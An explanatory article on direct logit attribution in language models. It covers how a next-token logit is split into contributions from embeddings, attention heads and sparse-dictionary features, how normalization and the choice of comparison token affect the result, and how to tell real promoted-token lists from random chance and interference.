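# Direct logit attribution: tracing a next-token prediction to internal features, and telling signal from noise

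## What a prediction, a feature and an attribution are

Direct logit attribution is a technique for explaining why a language model predicts one word rather than another. The model gives every possible next word a numerical score, called a logit, and the technique splits that score into the amount each part of the model added. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks as well as their outputs. The arithmetic is short and depends on how a transformer, the dominant architecture of current language models, builds a prediction.

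### From a prompt to a probability

The natural next word after the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used sentences of this pattern to study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers.

The model first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in GPT-2 has 50,257 entries. This prompt becomes fourteen tokens, one for each of its thirteen words and one for the comma, but a token can also be a piece of a word or a single byte. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of the Arabic letter ث, which takes two tokens, neither of which is a letter by itself. An embedding matrix then maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers that has 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2.

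This vector, with information about the token's position added, is the starting state of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one; through them the second token, "Mary", can affect what follows the fourteenth. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Its final state is a plain sum, with x for the embedding and a and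 m for the attention and MLP outputs of each layer:

h = x + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

After the last layer the model normalizes h, bringing it to a standard scale that depends on the prompt, which is why an attribution has to hold that scale fixed. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into logits. It has one vector u for each token t in the vocabulary, and the logit is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply matching entries, then add up):

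ℓₜ = uₜ · h

A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary:

pₜ = exp(ℓₜ) / Σᵥ exp(ℓᵥ)

Adding the same number c to every logit changes none of these probabilities. Each exponential is multiplied by exp(c), and so is their sum, so the factor cancels. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 102, 101 and 100. A single logit therefore means little by itself, and a part of the model that raises all logits equally does not change the prediction.

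The gap between two logits matters because it determines the ratio of the two probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John kind, Wang and colleagues found that the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. That gap makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words other than the two names.

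### Tied and untied embeddings

The embedding and the unembedding each hold one vector per vocabulary token. Some models use the same matrix for both, which is called tying the embeddings, while models with untied embeddings learn two separate matrices. GPT-2's embeddings are tied. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, note that Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied embeddings from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 as untied. Tying saves the most memory, relative to model size, in small models. In the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, which is untied, the two matrices make up more than 73% of all parameters.

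The unembedding does not undo the embedding. A token's embedding passes directly along the residual stream to the output, and Elhage and colleagues observe that this direct path tends to encode which token usually comes next, such as "Obama" after "Barack". *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that in untied models a token's embedding and unembedding vectors are largely orthogonal, that is, at right angles. Attributing a logit in such a model requires the unembedding, because the embedding would give unrelated numbers.

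Tied embeddings use one matrix for both input and output, so there is no choice between the two, but the shared matrix is more like an output matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After fitting a linear map between the matrices, they found that the tied matrix had an average similarity of 0.72 to the untied output matrix and 0.53 to the untied input matrix, where 1 would mean identical directions. They attribute this bias to early training, when the learning signal from the output side is much stronger.

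### From neurons to features

A prediction could be credited to neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP after its nonlinear step, but most neurons are hard to interpret. One neuron in the small model studied by Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic.

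The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions, so features must share dimensions. A space of n dimensions can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a tiny network with five features and two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

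Superposition causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Rarely active features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint signals, but a linear readout cannot. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) study the smallest case, two sparse features in one dimension. A nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. This limit matters for attribution because the unembedding is a linear readout. Bricken and colleagues suspect that interference causes the many small weights that connect a feature to unrelated tokens.

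Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to only one context and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training will favour the neuron with two meanings even though nothing is in superposition.

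Whatever the cause, the practical answer since 2023 has been to stop reading neurons and to learn better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a vector x from inside the model and rebuilds it from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes the activations f and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

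E is the encoder's matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature i has an activation fᵢ, which measures how strongly it is present, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which is its direction. A feature fires when its activation is above zero. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the activations, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero on any given token. The dictionaries in that study ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, for an MLP with 512 neurons.

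The meaning of a decoder vector depends on where the autoencoder is placed. Bricken and colleagues placed theirs on the MLP's neurons, so a decoder vector must be multiplied by the MLP's second matrix to give its contribution to the residual stream. An autoencoder placed on the residual stream reconstructs the whole state at that point, including everything earlier layers added. Adding contributions from two such autoencoders at different depths therefore counts some of the same material twice.

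A transcoder avoids the overlap by imitating the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give it nearly the same equations and a different target:

f = ReLU(Ex + c)

MLP(x) ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

A transcoder's encoder takes the MLP's input, and its decoder approximates the MLP's output, which is what the layer adds to the residual stream. This change of target did not make the features harder to understand. The researchers examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's interpretable.

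A readable feature is not necessarily a unit that the model uses. Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their features. They also describe absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over part of a general one's direction, so that a feature for words starting with S may fail to fire on "short". These faults in the dictionary of features also affect any attribution that uses it.

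### Splitting a logit into parts

The final state h is a sum, and the dot product distributes over sums, so the logit of each token t is also a sum, uₜ · x + uₜ · a₁ + uₜ · m₁ and so on. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full expression, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. If a transcoder breaks an MLP output into features, the same rule applies, and feature i adds fᵢ × (dᵢ · uₜ) to the logit of token t, leaving aside the normalization. For example, a feature with activation 4 whose decoder vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the unembedding vector of "Mary" adds 2 to the logit of "Mary". This amount is the feature's contribution, and it is direct because it counts only the route straight to the output. Any effect the feature has through later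 layers is included in the terms of those layers.

### How the method arose

The idea of applying a model's unembedding to its internal states goes back to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. In it, nostalgebraist unembedded GPT-2's residual stream after each layer as if that layer were the last, and named the method the logit lens. The intermediate predictions were often wrong but plausible. For example, where the text continued "an autoregressive", with the word split after "aut", earlier layers predicted "oreceptor" and later ones predicted "oregressive".

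The logit lens works less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a passage on which it yields nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, and adds a learned correction for each layer. The later Jacobian lens applies the average linear effect of the remaining layers before unembedding.

A lens of this kind applies to the whole state at once. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues made the case for splitting the state into parts, working with very small transformers that had only attention layers. They expanded the equations to write the output as a sum of paths, each running from an input token to the logits, and examined each path separately.

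Wang and colleagues applied this approach to a real model and task the following year. For the heads with the largest direct effect, they measured how far the output pointed along the unembedding vectors of the two names. Three heads in the later layers copied names. The more strongly one of them attended to a name, the further its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Two others lowered the logits of the names they attended to, so part of the model worked against the correct answer. The full account of the task involved 26 heads.

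A head is still a coarse unit, because its output mixes everything it has copied. In autumn 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models, which made it possible to use the same projection on features. Bricken and colleagues projected each feature's decoder vector through to the unembedding to get a weight for every token in the vocabulary.

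### What there is to know about a feature

It takes separate measurements to find out when a feature fires, which tokens it promotes, and what changes if someone removes it. Bricken and colleagues made all three for a feature that responds to Arabic script.

For the first, they ran text through the model and recorded the activations. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at activations above 5.

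The list of promoted tokens came from the weights alone. Most tokens in the vocabulary scored near zero, while a small, separate cluster of Arabic characters and the bytes that begin them scored much higher. Such a list can overstate a feature's effect, because the weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, or the feature may fire only where other features have already made those tokens very unlikely.

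So the researchers also set the feature to zero (ablation) and checked the predictions again. The model got worse at predicting Arabic text and slightly better at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts, which agreed with the other two measurements. But their model had only one layer, so the feature acted almost linearly on the logits, with no later layers in between. In a deeper model, removing a feature can leave the output unchanged even if the feature has a clear list of promoted tokens.

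## Computing how much a feature adds to a token's score

The product fᵢ × (dᵢ · uₜ) would be a feature's exact contribution to a token's logit if the model had no final normalization, but real models have one. Their logits also include terms that don't come from any feature: attention outputs, biases, and the feature dictionary's reconstruction error. A calculation that accounts for the normalization and all of these terms can be checked, because its parts must add up to the model's logit.

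### The calculation

Many current models normalize with RMSNorm. It divides the final state h, which has n entries, by its root mean square σ, and then multiplies each entry by a learned number. These learned numbers form a vector g, the gain. With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication:

σ = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²) / n)

ℓₜ = uₜ · (g ⊙ h) / σ

Every part of the model that wrote to h affects σ, so the logit does not divide cleanly among the parts. The usual solution is to freeze σ, which means taking its value from the actual run and treating it as a constant. The logit is then a plain sum again:

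1. Run the prompt. At the position that predicts the next token, record the final state h, the activation of every feature and the output of every attention layer.
2. Compute σ from h and keep that value throughout.
3. Fold the gain into the unembedding: wₜ = g ⊙ uₜ.
4. For each active feature, multiply the activation by the dot product of the decoder vector and wₜ, and divide by σ.
5. Treat everything else in h the same way: the embedding, the attention outputs, the dictionary's bias vectors, and the reconstruction error, which is the true value minus the dictionary's version of it.
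6. Add up all the parts and compare the total with the model's own logit.

Step 4 is the attribution formula:

cᵢₜ = fᵢ × (dᵢ · wₜ) / σ

For a model with a transcoder at every MLP, the whole sum is as follows, where b and e stand for each layer's dictionary bias and reconstruction error:

ℓₜ = (x + Σ a + Σ fᵢdᵢ + Σ b + Σ e) · wₜ / σ

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean before dividing, and then adds a learned bias. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that researchers can fold the mean subtraction, gain and bias into neighbouring weights. The bias then adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, whatever the prompt. Only the division by σ still has to be done on every run.

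The total in step 6 may be slightly off. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied why Qwen3.5-2B prefers "verify" to "assume" after a prompt about an unchecked source. The true gap between the two logits was 4.31, and the contributions of the embedding and the layers summed to 0.04 more. Rounding could plausibly explain an error of that size. A much larger error suggests a missing term, such as the gain or a bias.

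Some published formulas omit the normalization. For example, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) leave it out in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* when they look for attention heads that favour a user's instruction over a conflicting system instruction. Omitting σ matters little there, because they compare two contributions to the same logit at the same position, and the same σ would divide both. But omitting the gain can put the contributions in the wrong order, because the gain weights some dimensions of the stream more than others.

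The open-source library *circuit-tracer* automates the calculation for models that already have trained transcoders. It computes the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error term on the output logits.

### A worked example

In a toy model, the residual stream has three dimensions and the gain is 1 everywhere. After a prompt about capitals, the final state is (2, 2, 2), so σ = √(12 / 3) = 2. Three features produced this state, each with an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of length 1. A France feature writes along the first axis, a Britain feature along the second and a city feature along the third. The unembedding vectors are (3, 0, 2) for "Paris" and (1, 1, 2) for "London".

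Dividing the state by 2 gives (1, 1, 1), so the logit of "Paris" is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 and the logit of "London" is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The city feature adds 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 to each of them. The full attribution is:

| Feature | Adds to "Paris" | Adds to "London" | Adds to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| France | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Britain | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The city feature supplies two fifths of the logit of "Paris" but doesn't affect the difference between the two cities' logits. The Britain feature adds nothing to the logit of "Paris", so it would be missing from a list of contributions to that logit, but it halves the lead that the France feature gives "Paris" over the other city.

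### Choosing the score to explain

An amount that raises every logit equally cancels in the softmax, so a single logit is a poor target for explanation. He et al. describe the alternatives with one formula, which replaces wₜ with a weighted sum of the unembedding vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. A weight of 1 on "Paris" and 0 on every other token gives the single logit. Changing the weight on "London" to −1 gives the logit difference. Whenever the weights sum to zero, any contribution that is equal for all tokens cancels.

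The choice of comparison token can change which features get credit. Suppose the vocabulary also contains "French", with the unembedding vector (3, 0, 0) and therefore a logit of 3. "Paris" leads "French" by 2, and the city feature accounts for all of that lead. The France feature, which put "Paris" ahead of "London", adds nothing. Both attributions are correct, because the comparison with "London" explains why the model chose this city, while the comparison with "French" explains why it chose a city name over an adjective.

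The comparison token should therefore be the alternative answer that the question is about, such as the other name in the sentences about Mary and John. If no single alternative stands out, the comparison can be an average. He et al. compare one group of tokens with another, such as words used to decline a question with words used to answer it, or compare the top token with a weighted average of its alternatives.

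Subtracting the mean logit of the whole vocabulary, called centring, doesn't require choosing a rival token. But that mean covers tens of thousands of tokens, most of which were never plausible. A feature that raises all city names equally would score highly because few tokens are city names, even though it doesn't help pick out the right city. Centring helps explain why a certain kind of word came up, but a logit difference is better for explaining why one candidate beat another.

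If two candidate answers begin with the same token, every feature contributes zero to their logit difference at that position, so the comparison has to move to the first position where the answers differ.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, use a logit difference to look for features behind factual errors in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers. Their contrastive score compares the wrong answer with the correct one:

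Cᵢ = fᵢ × dᵢ · (u_wrong − u_correct)

They rank features by the average size of this score over their training data and keep the top 100. A simple classifier then uses the activations of those features to flag false answers. The classifier is necessary because computing the score requires a known right answer and a known wrong one. The score can therefore be used to select features on labelled examples, but not to check a new answer.

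The score is the difference between a feature's contributions to two tokens, so a positive score does not show whether the feature raises one token, suppresses the other, or does both. In the worked example, the France feature scores +2 for "Paris" over "London" while raising both. A positive score is therefore not enough to support Chen and colleagues' reading that the feature both raises the wrong token and suppresses the correct one. Anyone claiming either effect should also report the two contributions separately.

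Their formula also omits σ. This can change the ranking when scores are averaged over many prompts, because without σ, prompts with large final states count for more. It cannot change the ranking on a single prompt, since σ would divide every score at that position by the same number.

Gemma models complicate this further by capping the logits. In Gemma 4, as He and colleagues describe, a logit ℓ becomes 30 × tanh(ℓ / 30), which keeps every final score between −30 and 30. The cap preserves the order of the tokens but shrinks the gaps between them. Logits of 25 and 20 become about 20.5 and 17.5, so the gap falls from 5 to 3, and the odds of the first token over the second fall from about 148 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

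Contributions add up to the logit only before the cap is applied, because tanh is not linear. Researchers computing attributions for such a model should therefore use the uncapped logits and say that they did.

### What a frozen normalization hides

Removing the city feature from the worked example shows the error introduced by freezing σ. The final state becomes (2, 2, 0), and its root mean square falls from 2 to about 1.63. The logits drop to about 3.67 and 2.45, so each loses less than the 2 attributed to the feature. The lead of "Paris" grows from 1 to about 1.22, although the feature's attributed contribution to that lead was zero.

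The next table shows the same test for all three features. The direct effect is the difference with the feature present minus the difference after removing it from the final state and recomputing σ.

| Feature | Contribution, σ frozen | Direct effect, σ recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| City | 0 | −0.22 |
| France | +2 | +2.22 |
| Britain | −1 | −1.45 |
| Sum | +1 | +0.55 |

The frozen contributions add up to the true difference of 1, and the direct effects do not. A short formula connects the two columns. Let σ′ be the root mean square after the removal, and let κ = σ / σ′. If S is the score being explained and c is the feature's frozen contribution to it, then:

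direct effect = κc − (κ − 1)S

The first term is the rescaled contribution. The second does not depend on which tokens the feature promotes. It arises because removing any of these features shortens the state, and dividing by a smaller number widens every remaining gap. For the city feature, κ is about 1.22, c is 0 and S is 1, which gives −0.22.

Small features have the same problem, because c and κ − 1 shrink together and their ratio stays about the same. But if a small feature's vector is at right angles to the final state, removing it barely changes the state's length, so the frozen value is nearly exact.

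Baroni and colleagues measured this discrepancy in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For every attention head, they computed the frozen contribution to the correct token's logit and the direct effect of subtracting the head's output from the final state. The two differed on average by 49% of the typical direct effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. As a control, they fine-tuned the model to work without LayerNorm, and the discrepancy fell to exactly zero. They attributed a single logit, where S is the entire logit, so the 49% may not carry over to logit differences.

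*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), an earlier study of the same model, had a more reassuring result. It examined how GPT-2 completes a range of years with a later year. For individual neurons in one late MLP, it compared contributions that skip the normalization with direct effects that include it, and found that the results differed only in magnitude. The two findings are compatible, because a contribution can correctly show which tokens a component favours and still be off by half on how much it favours them.

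Some components, like the city feature in the contest between the two capitals, act almost entirely through the normalization. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, whose large output weights shift all logits about equally, so their attribution to a logit difference is almost zero. But they also change σ, which widens or narrows all the gaps between logits and so affects how confident the prediction is. Baroni and colleagues found that replacing the activation of each of three such neurons with its average made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

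The frozen contribution is the right number for dividing up a logit. Predicting what would happen if the feature were removed from the final state requires the recomputed effect. Neither number accounts for later layers, which may already have erased what the feature added.

### Choosing the dictionary

The terms in the sum depend on where the dictionary is applied in the model. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the last layer decomposes the whole final state. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) write such a state as the sum of the active features times their activations, a bias vector, and an error term. The sum has no separate terms for attention because the state already includes attention's output. This attribution is complete and simple, but it does not show which layer produced a feature's content.

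An autoencoder at an earlier layer covers only the state up to that layer, so the outputs of all later layers enter the sum as separate terms.

Summing feature contributions across residual-stream autoencoders at different layers counts the same content more than once, because the autoencoders overlap in what they represent. For example, a feature at layer 10 might add 2 to the logit of "Paris". If no later layer changes that part of the stream, the autoencoders at layers 11 and 12 will each have a feature for the same content that also adds 2. The three contributions total 6, but the content adds only 2 to the model's actual logit.

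Chen and colleagues rank features from a range of neighbouring layers in one list of 100. Content that persists through several layers can fill several places, so the list may contain well under 100 distinct causes. This repetition doesn't distort a total, because they don't add the scores up.

Transcoders do not overlap in this way, so their features can go into one sum across all layers, together with the attention outputs.

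In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. Its direct contribution is therefore its activation times the sum of the dot products, one for each decoder vector, divided by σ. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method in 2025 and used a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLPs of an 18-layer model.

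Every dictionary leaves some error, which can be large for a particular score even when the overall fit is good. He and colleagues provide the clearest numbers, though their dictionary is unusual because they trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors of the unembedding matrix. Their "readout features" therefore split up the token's side of the dot product rather than the model's state. For one Gemma 4 model, the dictionary captured 83% of the variance in those vectors, but when they replaced the unembedding with the reconstruction, the top token stayed the same in only 33% of cases.

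The error also depends on which scores are compared. Across five Qwen and Gemma models, the reconstructed gap between the top token and the vocabulary mean had a median error of about 2% and always had the right sign. For the gap between the top token and the runner-up, the median error was about 34%, and the sign was wrong in 18% of cases. Researchers often most want to explain predictions where the top two scores are close, but there a modest error can exceed the whole gap, in which case the features do not explain why the top token scored higher.

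### From one prompt to the weights alone

In the attribution formula, only the activation fᵢ and the scale σ depend on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues similarly separate one transcoder feature's influence on another into an activation that varies with the input and a dot product that depends only on the trained weights.

Dropping the two prompt-dependent quantities leaves dᵢ · wₜ, which you can compute for the entire vocabulary without running the model. Sorting the tokens by this value gives the feature's promoted-token list. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) uses statistics of these values, among other predictors, to predict which features will have side effects when added to the residual stream to steer a model.

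A token can rank high on a feature's promoted-token list even when the feature adds little to its logit, because the list does not depend on the feature's activation. If the feature's dot product with the token is 0.5 and σ is 2, an activation of 4 contributes 1 to the logit and an activation of 0.2 contributes 0.05.

The weights-only version also has no final state from which to compute σ. Liu and Deng instead apply the model's final normalization to each decoder vector as if it were the only thing in the stream. With RMSNorm, this rescales all of a feature's scores by the same factor, so the order of the tokens on its list doesn't change. It does affect comparisons between features, because it brings all decoder vectors to a common length.

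Liu and Deng checked how much such rescaling matters by ranking features in Gemma-2-9B with and without it. The average rank correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 across the layers they sampled. But these rankings were based on how features take part in attention, so they are only indirect evidence about logits.

### How many features share one prediction

An attribution usually ends with a list of the largest contributors, which covers less of the prediction the more widely the model spreads its computation. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) measured this spread for one easy prediction, the word "than" after "The cat is much bigger". In a conventional model with 125 million parameters, the logit of "than" had about 1,200 effective contributors, counting individual neurons and parts of attention heads.

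Oskin compared this with models of the same size built to be easier to interpret. Their units compute simple logical combinations such as "A and B" or "A and not B", and training pushes the inputs to these combinations towards 0 or 1. The same prediction had about 31 effective contributors in one such model and about 15 in another, whose training also penalized units for firing together. The largest were a unit that fires on words like "longer" and "more" and an attention head that attends to "bigger", which each added 2.9 to the logit, and a second comparative unit, which added 1.9.

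A list of three contributors is a fair explanation of that prediction. But even in the readable models, less clear-cut predictions, such as the word after "They will never", drew on hundreds of contributors. These results all come from small models that Oskin trained once each, so the exact counts could change with another run.

Sparse dictionaries are meant to shorten the list of contributions, but the list can still be long. The autoencoders that Chen and colleagues use have about 30 active features at each position. Transcoders of the same sparsity in all 42 layers of that model would give about 1,260 nonzero contributions to each logit. Some would be negligible, but probably not all. In the six models without a cap that He and colleagues tested, a typical score needed between 65 and 107 readout features to account for 80% of the total contribution, ignoring signs.

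The sign of a feature's contribution matters as much as its size. In the choice between "verify" and "assume", the final layer of Qwen3.5-2B added only 0.7 to the score difference in favour of "verify". Within that layer, readout features related to verifying and checking added 3.5, but others, including features for "assume" and similar verbs, cancelled most of it. A list of only the top few positive features would have made the layer's effect look much larger than it was.

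Many small terms can also cancel much of a large contribution. If ten features add 0.3 each and another 1,190 subtract 0.002 each, the ten total 3 and the rest total about −2.4, so contributions too small to list cancel about four fifths of the apparent effect. A list of top contributors should therefore include the largest negative ones, the sum of everything left out, and the reconstruction error.

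## Judging whether a feature's promoted tokens are more than noise

Sorting the vocabulary by dᵢ · wₜ produces a list of promoted tokens for any direction, even a random one, and people easily find themes in ten arbitrary words. A list is evidence about a feature only if its scores are higher, or its tokens more alike, than those from a random direction.

### What a random direction scores

Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Suppose the unembedding vectors pointed in independent random directions. A random vector of length 1 has n entries whose squares add to 1, so a typical entry has a magnitude of about 1/√n. The vector's cosine with any fixed direction has the same distribution as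 one of those entries. With n = 2,304, the cosines have a standard deviation of 1/48, or about 0.021.

Any one token has about one chance in 470,000 of landing at least 4.6 standard deviations above zero. But the list shows the highest of 256,000 tokens, and the expected maximum of that many random draws is about 4.6 standard deviations, or a cosine of 0.096. The tenth-highest would be near 0.082, so chance alone would produce a top-ten list with cosines in this range.

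The chance level depends on the model. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, so chance cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.036 and an expected maximum of about 0.15. A cosine of 0.12 is unremarkable in GPT-2 small, where about 22 tokens would reach it by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, the probability that any token would reach it by chance is only about one in a thousand.

Actual scores are dot products, so they also depend on the length of the decoder vector. A fair comparison therefore uses random directions of the same length:

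1. Centre the scores by subtracting the average of all the wₜ from each of them.
2. Draw a thousand random directions and scale each to the length of the feature's decoder vector.
3. Score the whole vocabulary with each one, and record the highest score, the tenth-highest and the standard deviation.
4. Find where the real feature falls among the thousand.

This procedure uses the model's own unembedding, whose vectors differ in length. A token with an unusually long vector scores far from zero on almost every direction, so it will appear near the top of many unrelated lists and near the bottom of many others.

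Related tokens also have similar vectors. In Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng measured the average cosine between the vectors of the ten tokens on each feature's list. The median at layer 27 was 0.33, whereas independent random vectors would give a value close to zero. So even a random direction can produce a coherent list. If it promotes "http", it will probably promote "HTTP" and "https" as well. A coherent list is therefore weak evidence that a feature is more than noise, unless the scores are also high.

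The unembedding vectors may also be concentrated in part of the space. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that a few directions often capture most of the variation in real text data, and that a model can arrange correlated features so that their overlap helps. If the unembedding vectors occupied only 576 of the 2,304 dimensions, a feature entirely within those dimensions would have cosines twice as large as the ideal calculation predicts, with an expected maximum of about 0.19. Its largest cosine would exceed that of nearly every random direction, even if the feature favoured no particular kind of token. Random mixtures of the dictionary's own decoder vectors are a stricter baseline, because they share whatever concentration the real features have.

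A check that needs less computation compares each token's score with the feature's other scores. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps a promoted token only if its score is at least 4 standard deviations from the feature's mean in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. If the scores were random and normally distributed, about 1.6 tokens would pass at the top of a GPT-2 list and 0.9 at the top of a Gemma list. One token just above the cutoff is therefore no evidence of signal, but five or six would be hard to explain by chance unless they were near-copies of one another.

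The researchers warn that these output tokens may be noisy, and they make them an optional part of a feature's description. They can check input tokens directly by running each one through the model to see whether the feature fires. This check gave validated descriptions, based on reliable trigger tokens, for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. It did not measure how many features promote a coherent set of output tokens.

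### Interference

A score can be far above the random baseline and still have no function, because superposition makes accidental overlap between unrelated directions unavoidable. This overlap is called interference.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses a small network to demonstrate interference. The network must pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and then recover them. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, so a 100-by-100 table of connections would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but 20 dimensions are too few to produce that table. If all 100 features keep their full strength, the entries that should be zero have a root mean square of at least 0.2, however the network arranges them. The same constraint applies to a language model, where thousands of features connect to hundreds of thousands of tokens through a few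 thousand dimensions.

One way to tell a real connection from interference is to remove it and measure the prediction loss. The loss rises if the connection was real, and falls or stays the same if it was interference. Retraining the network from a different random start also separates the two. In a toy model, the real connections were strong in both networks, while the interference in one was unrelated to the interference in the other.

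In a more realistic version of the toy model, real and accidental connections overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not reliably remove interference. Olah and colleagues point to the same overlap in a real feature that Bricken and colleagues had found for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Olah and colleagues describe their note as very preliminary, but later work found interference in a trained language model.

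*Circuit Tracing* had already reported this problem for connections between features. The raw weight between two features is the dot product of what the earlier one writes and what the later one reads. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest raw weights for a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Two features can have a large weight between them even if they never fire together, in which case the weight never affects a prediction. An attribution on a single prompt includes only the features active on that prompt, which excludes most of these connections and often makes attributions easier to interpret than raw weights.

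The researchers tried to correct the raw weights with statistics on which features fire together. If V is the raw weight, a the activation of the source feature and a′ that of the target, the corrected weight is:

V × average(a × a′) / average(a′)

With this ordering, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. But some connections with extremely small raw weights moved to the top because their features often fire together, so the ranking partly measures co-occurrence. It also handles inhibition badly, since a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time.

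For promoted tokens, the relevant question is whether a token is ever plausible where the feature fires. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* turns this into a number, called effectiveness, which estimates how much a connection changes the output probabilities. If a connection adds c to the logit of one token, and that token has probability p, the formula reduces to:

effectiveness = average of ½ × c² × p × (1 − p)

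A contribution of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million gives about 0.0000045. A contribution of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 20% gives 0.02, over four thousand times as much. A promoted-token list would rank the first token above the second.

The researchers trained a one-layer model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and examined how it completes the neurotransmitter name "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest weight running directly from "IN" to the output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight was about a thousandth as effective as the strongest connections, and whenever it changed the output, it made the prediction worse. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size removed "utions" from the top and moved the correct token, "E", up to second place.

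Some features had good token lists without any correction. A feature for Chinese text promoted Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these large weights improved predictions. Another feature fired on the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its list began with tokens from an unrelated script, and those weights were ineffective or harmful. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

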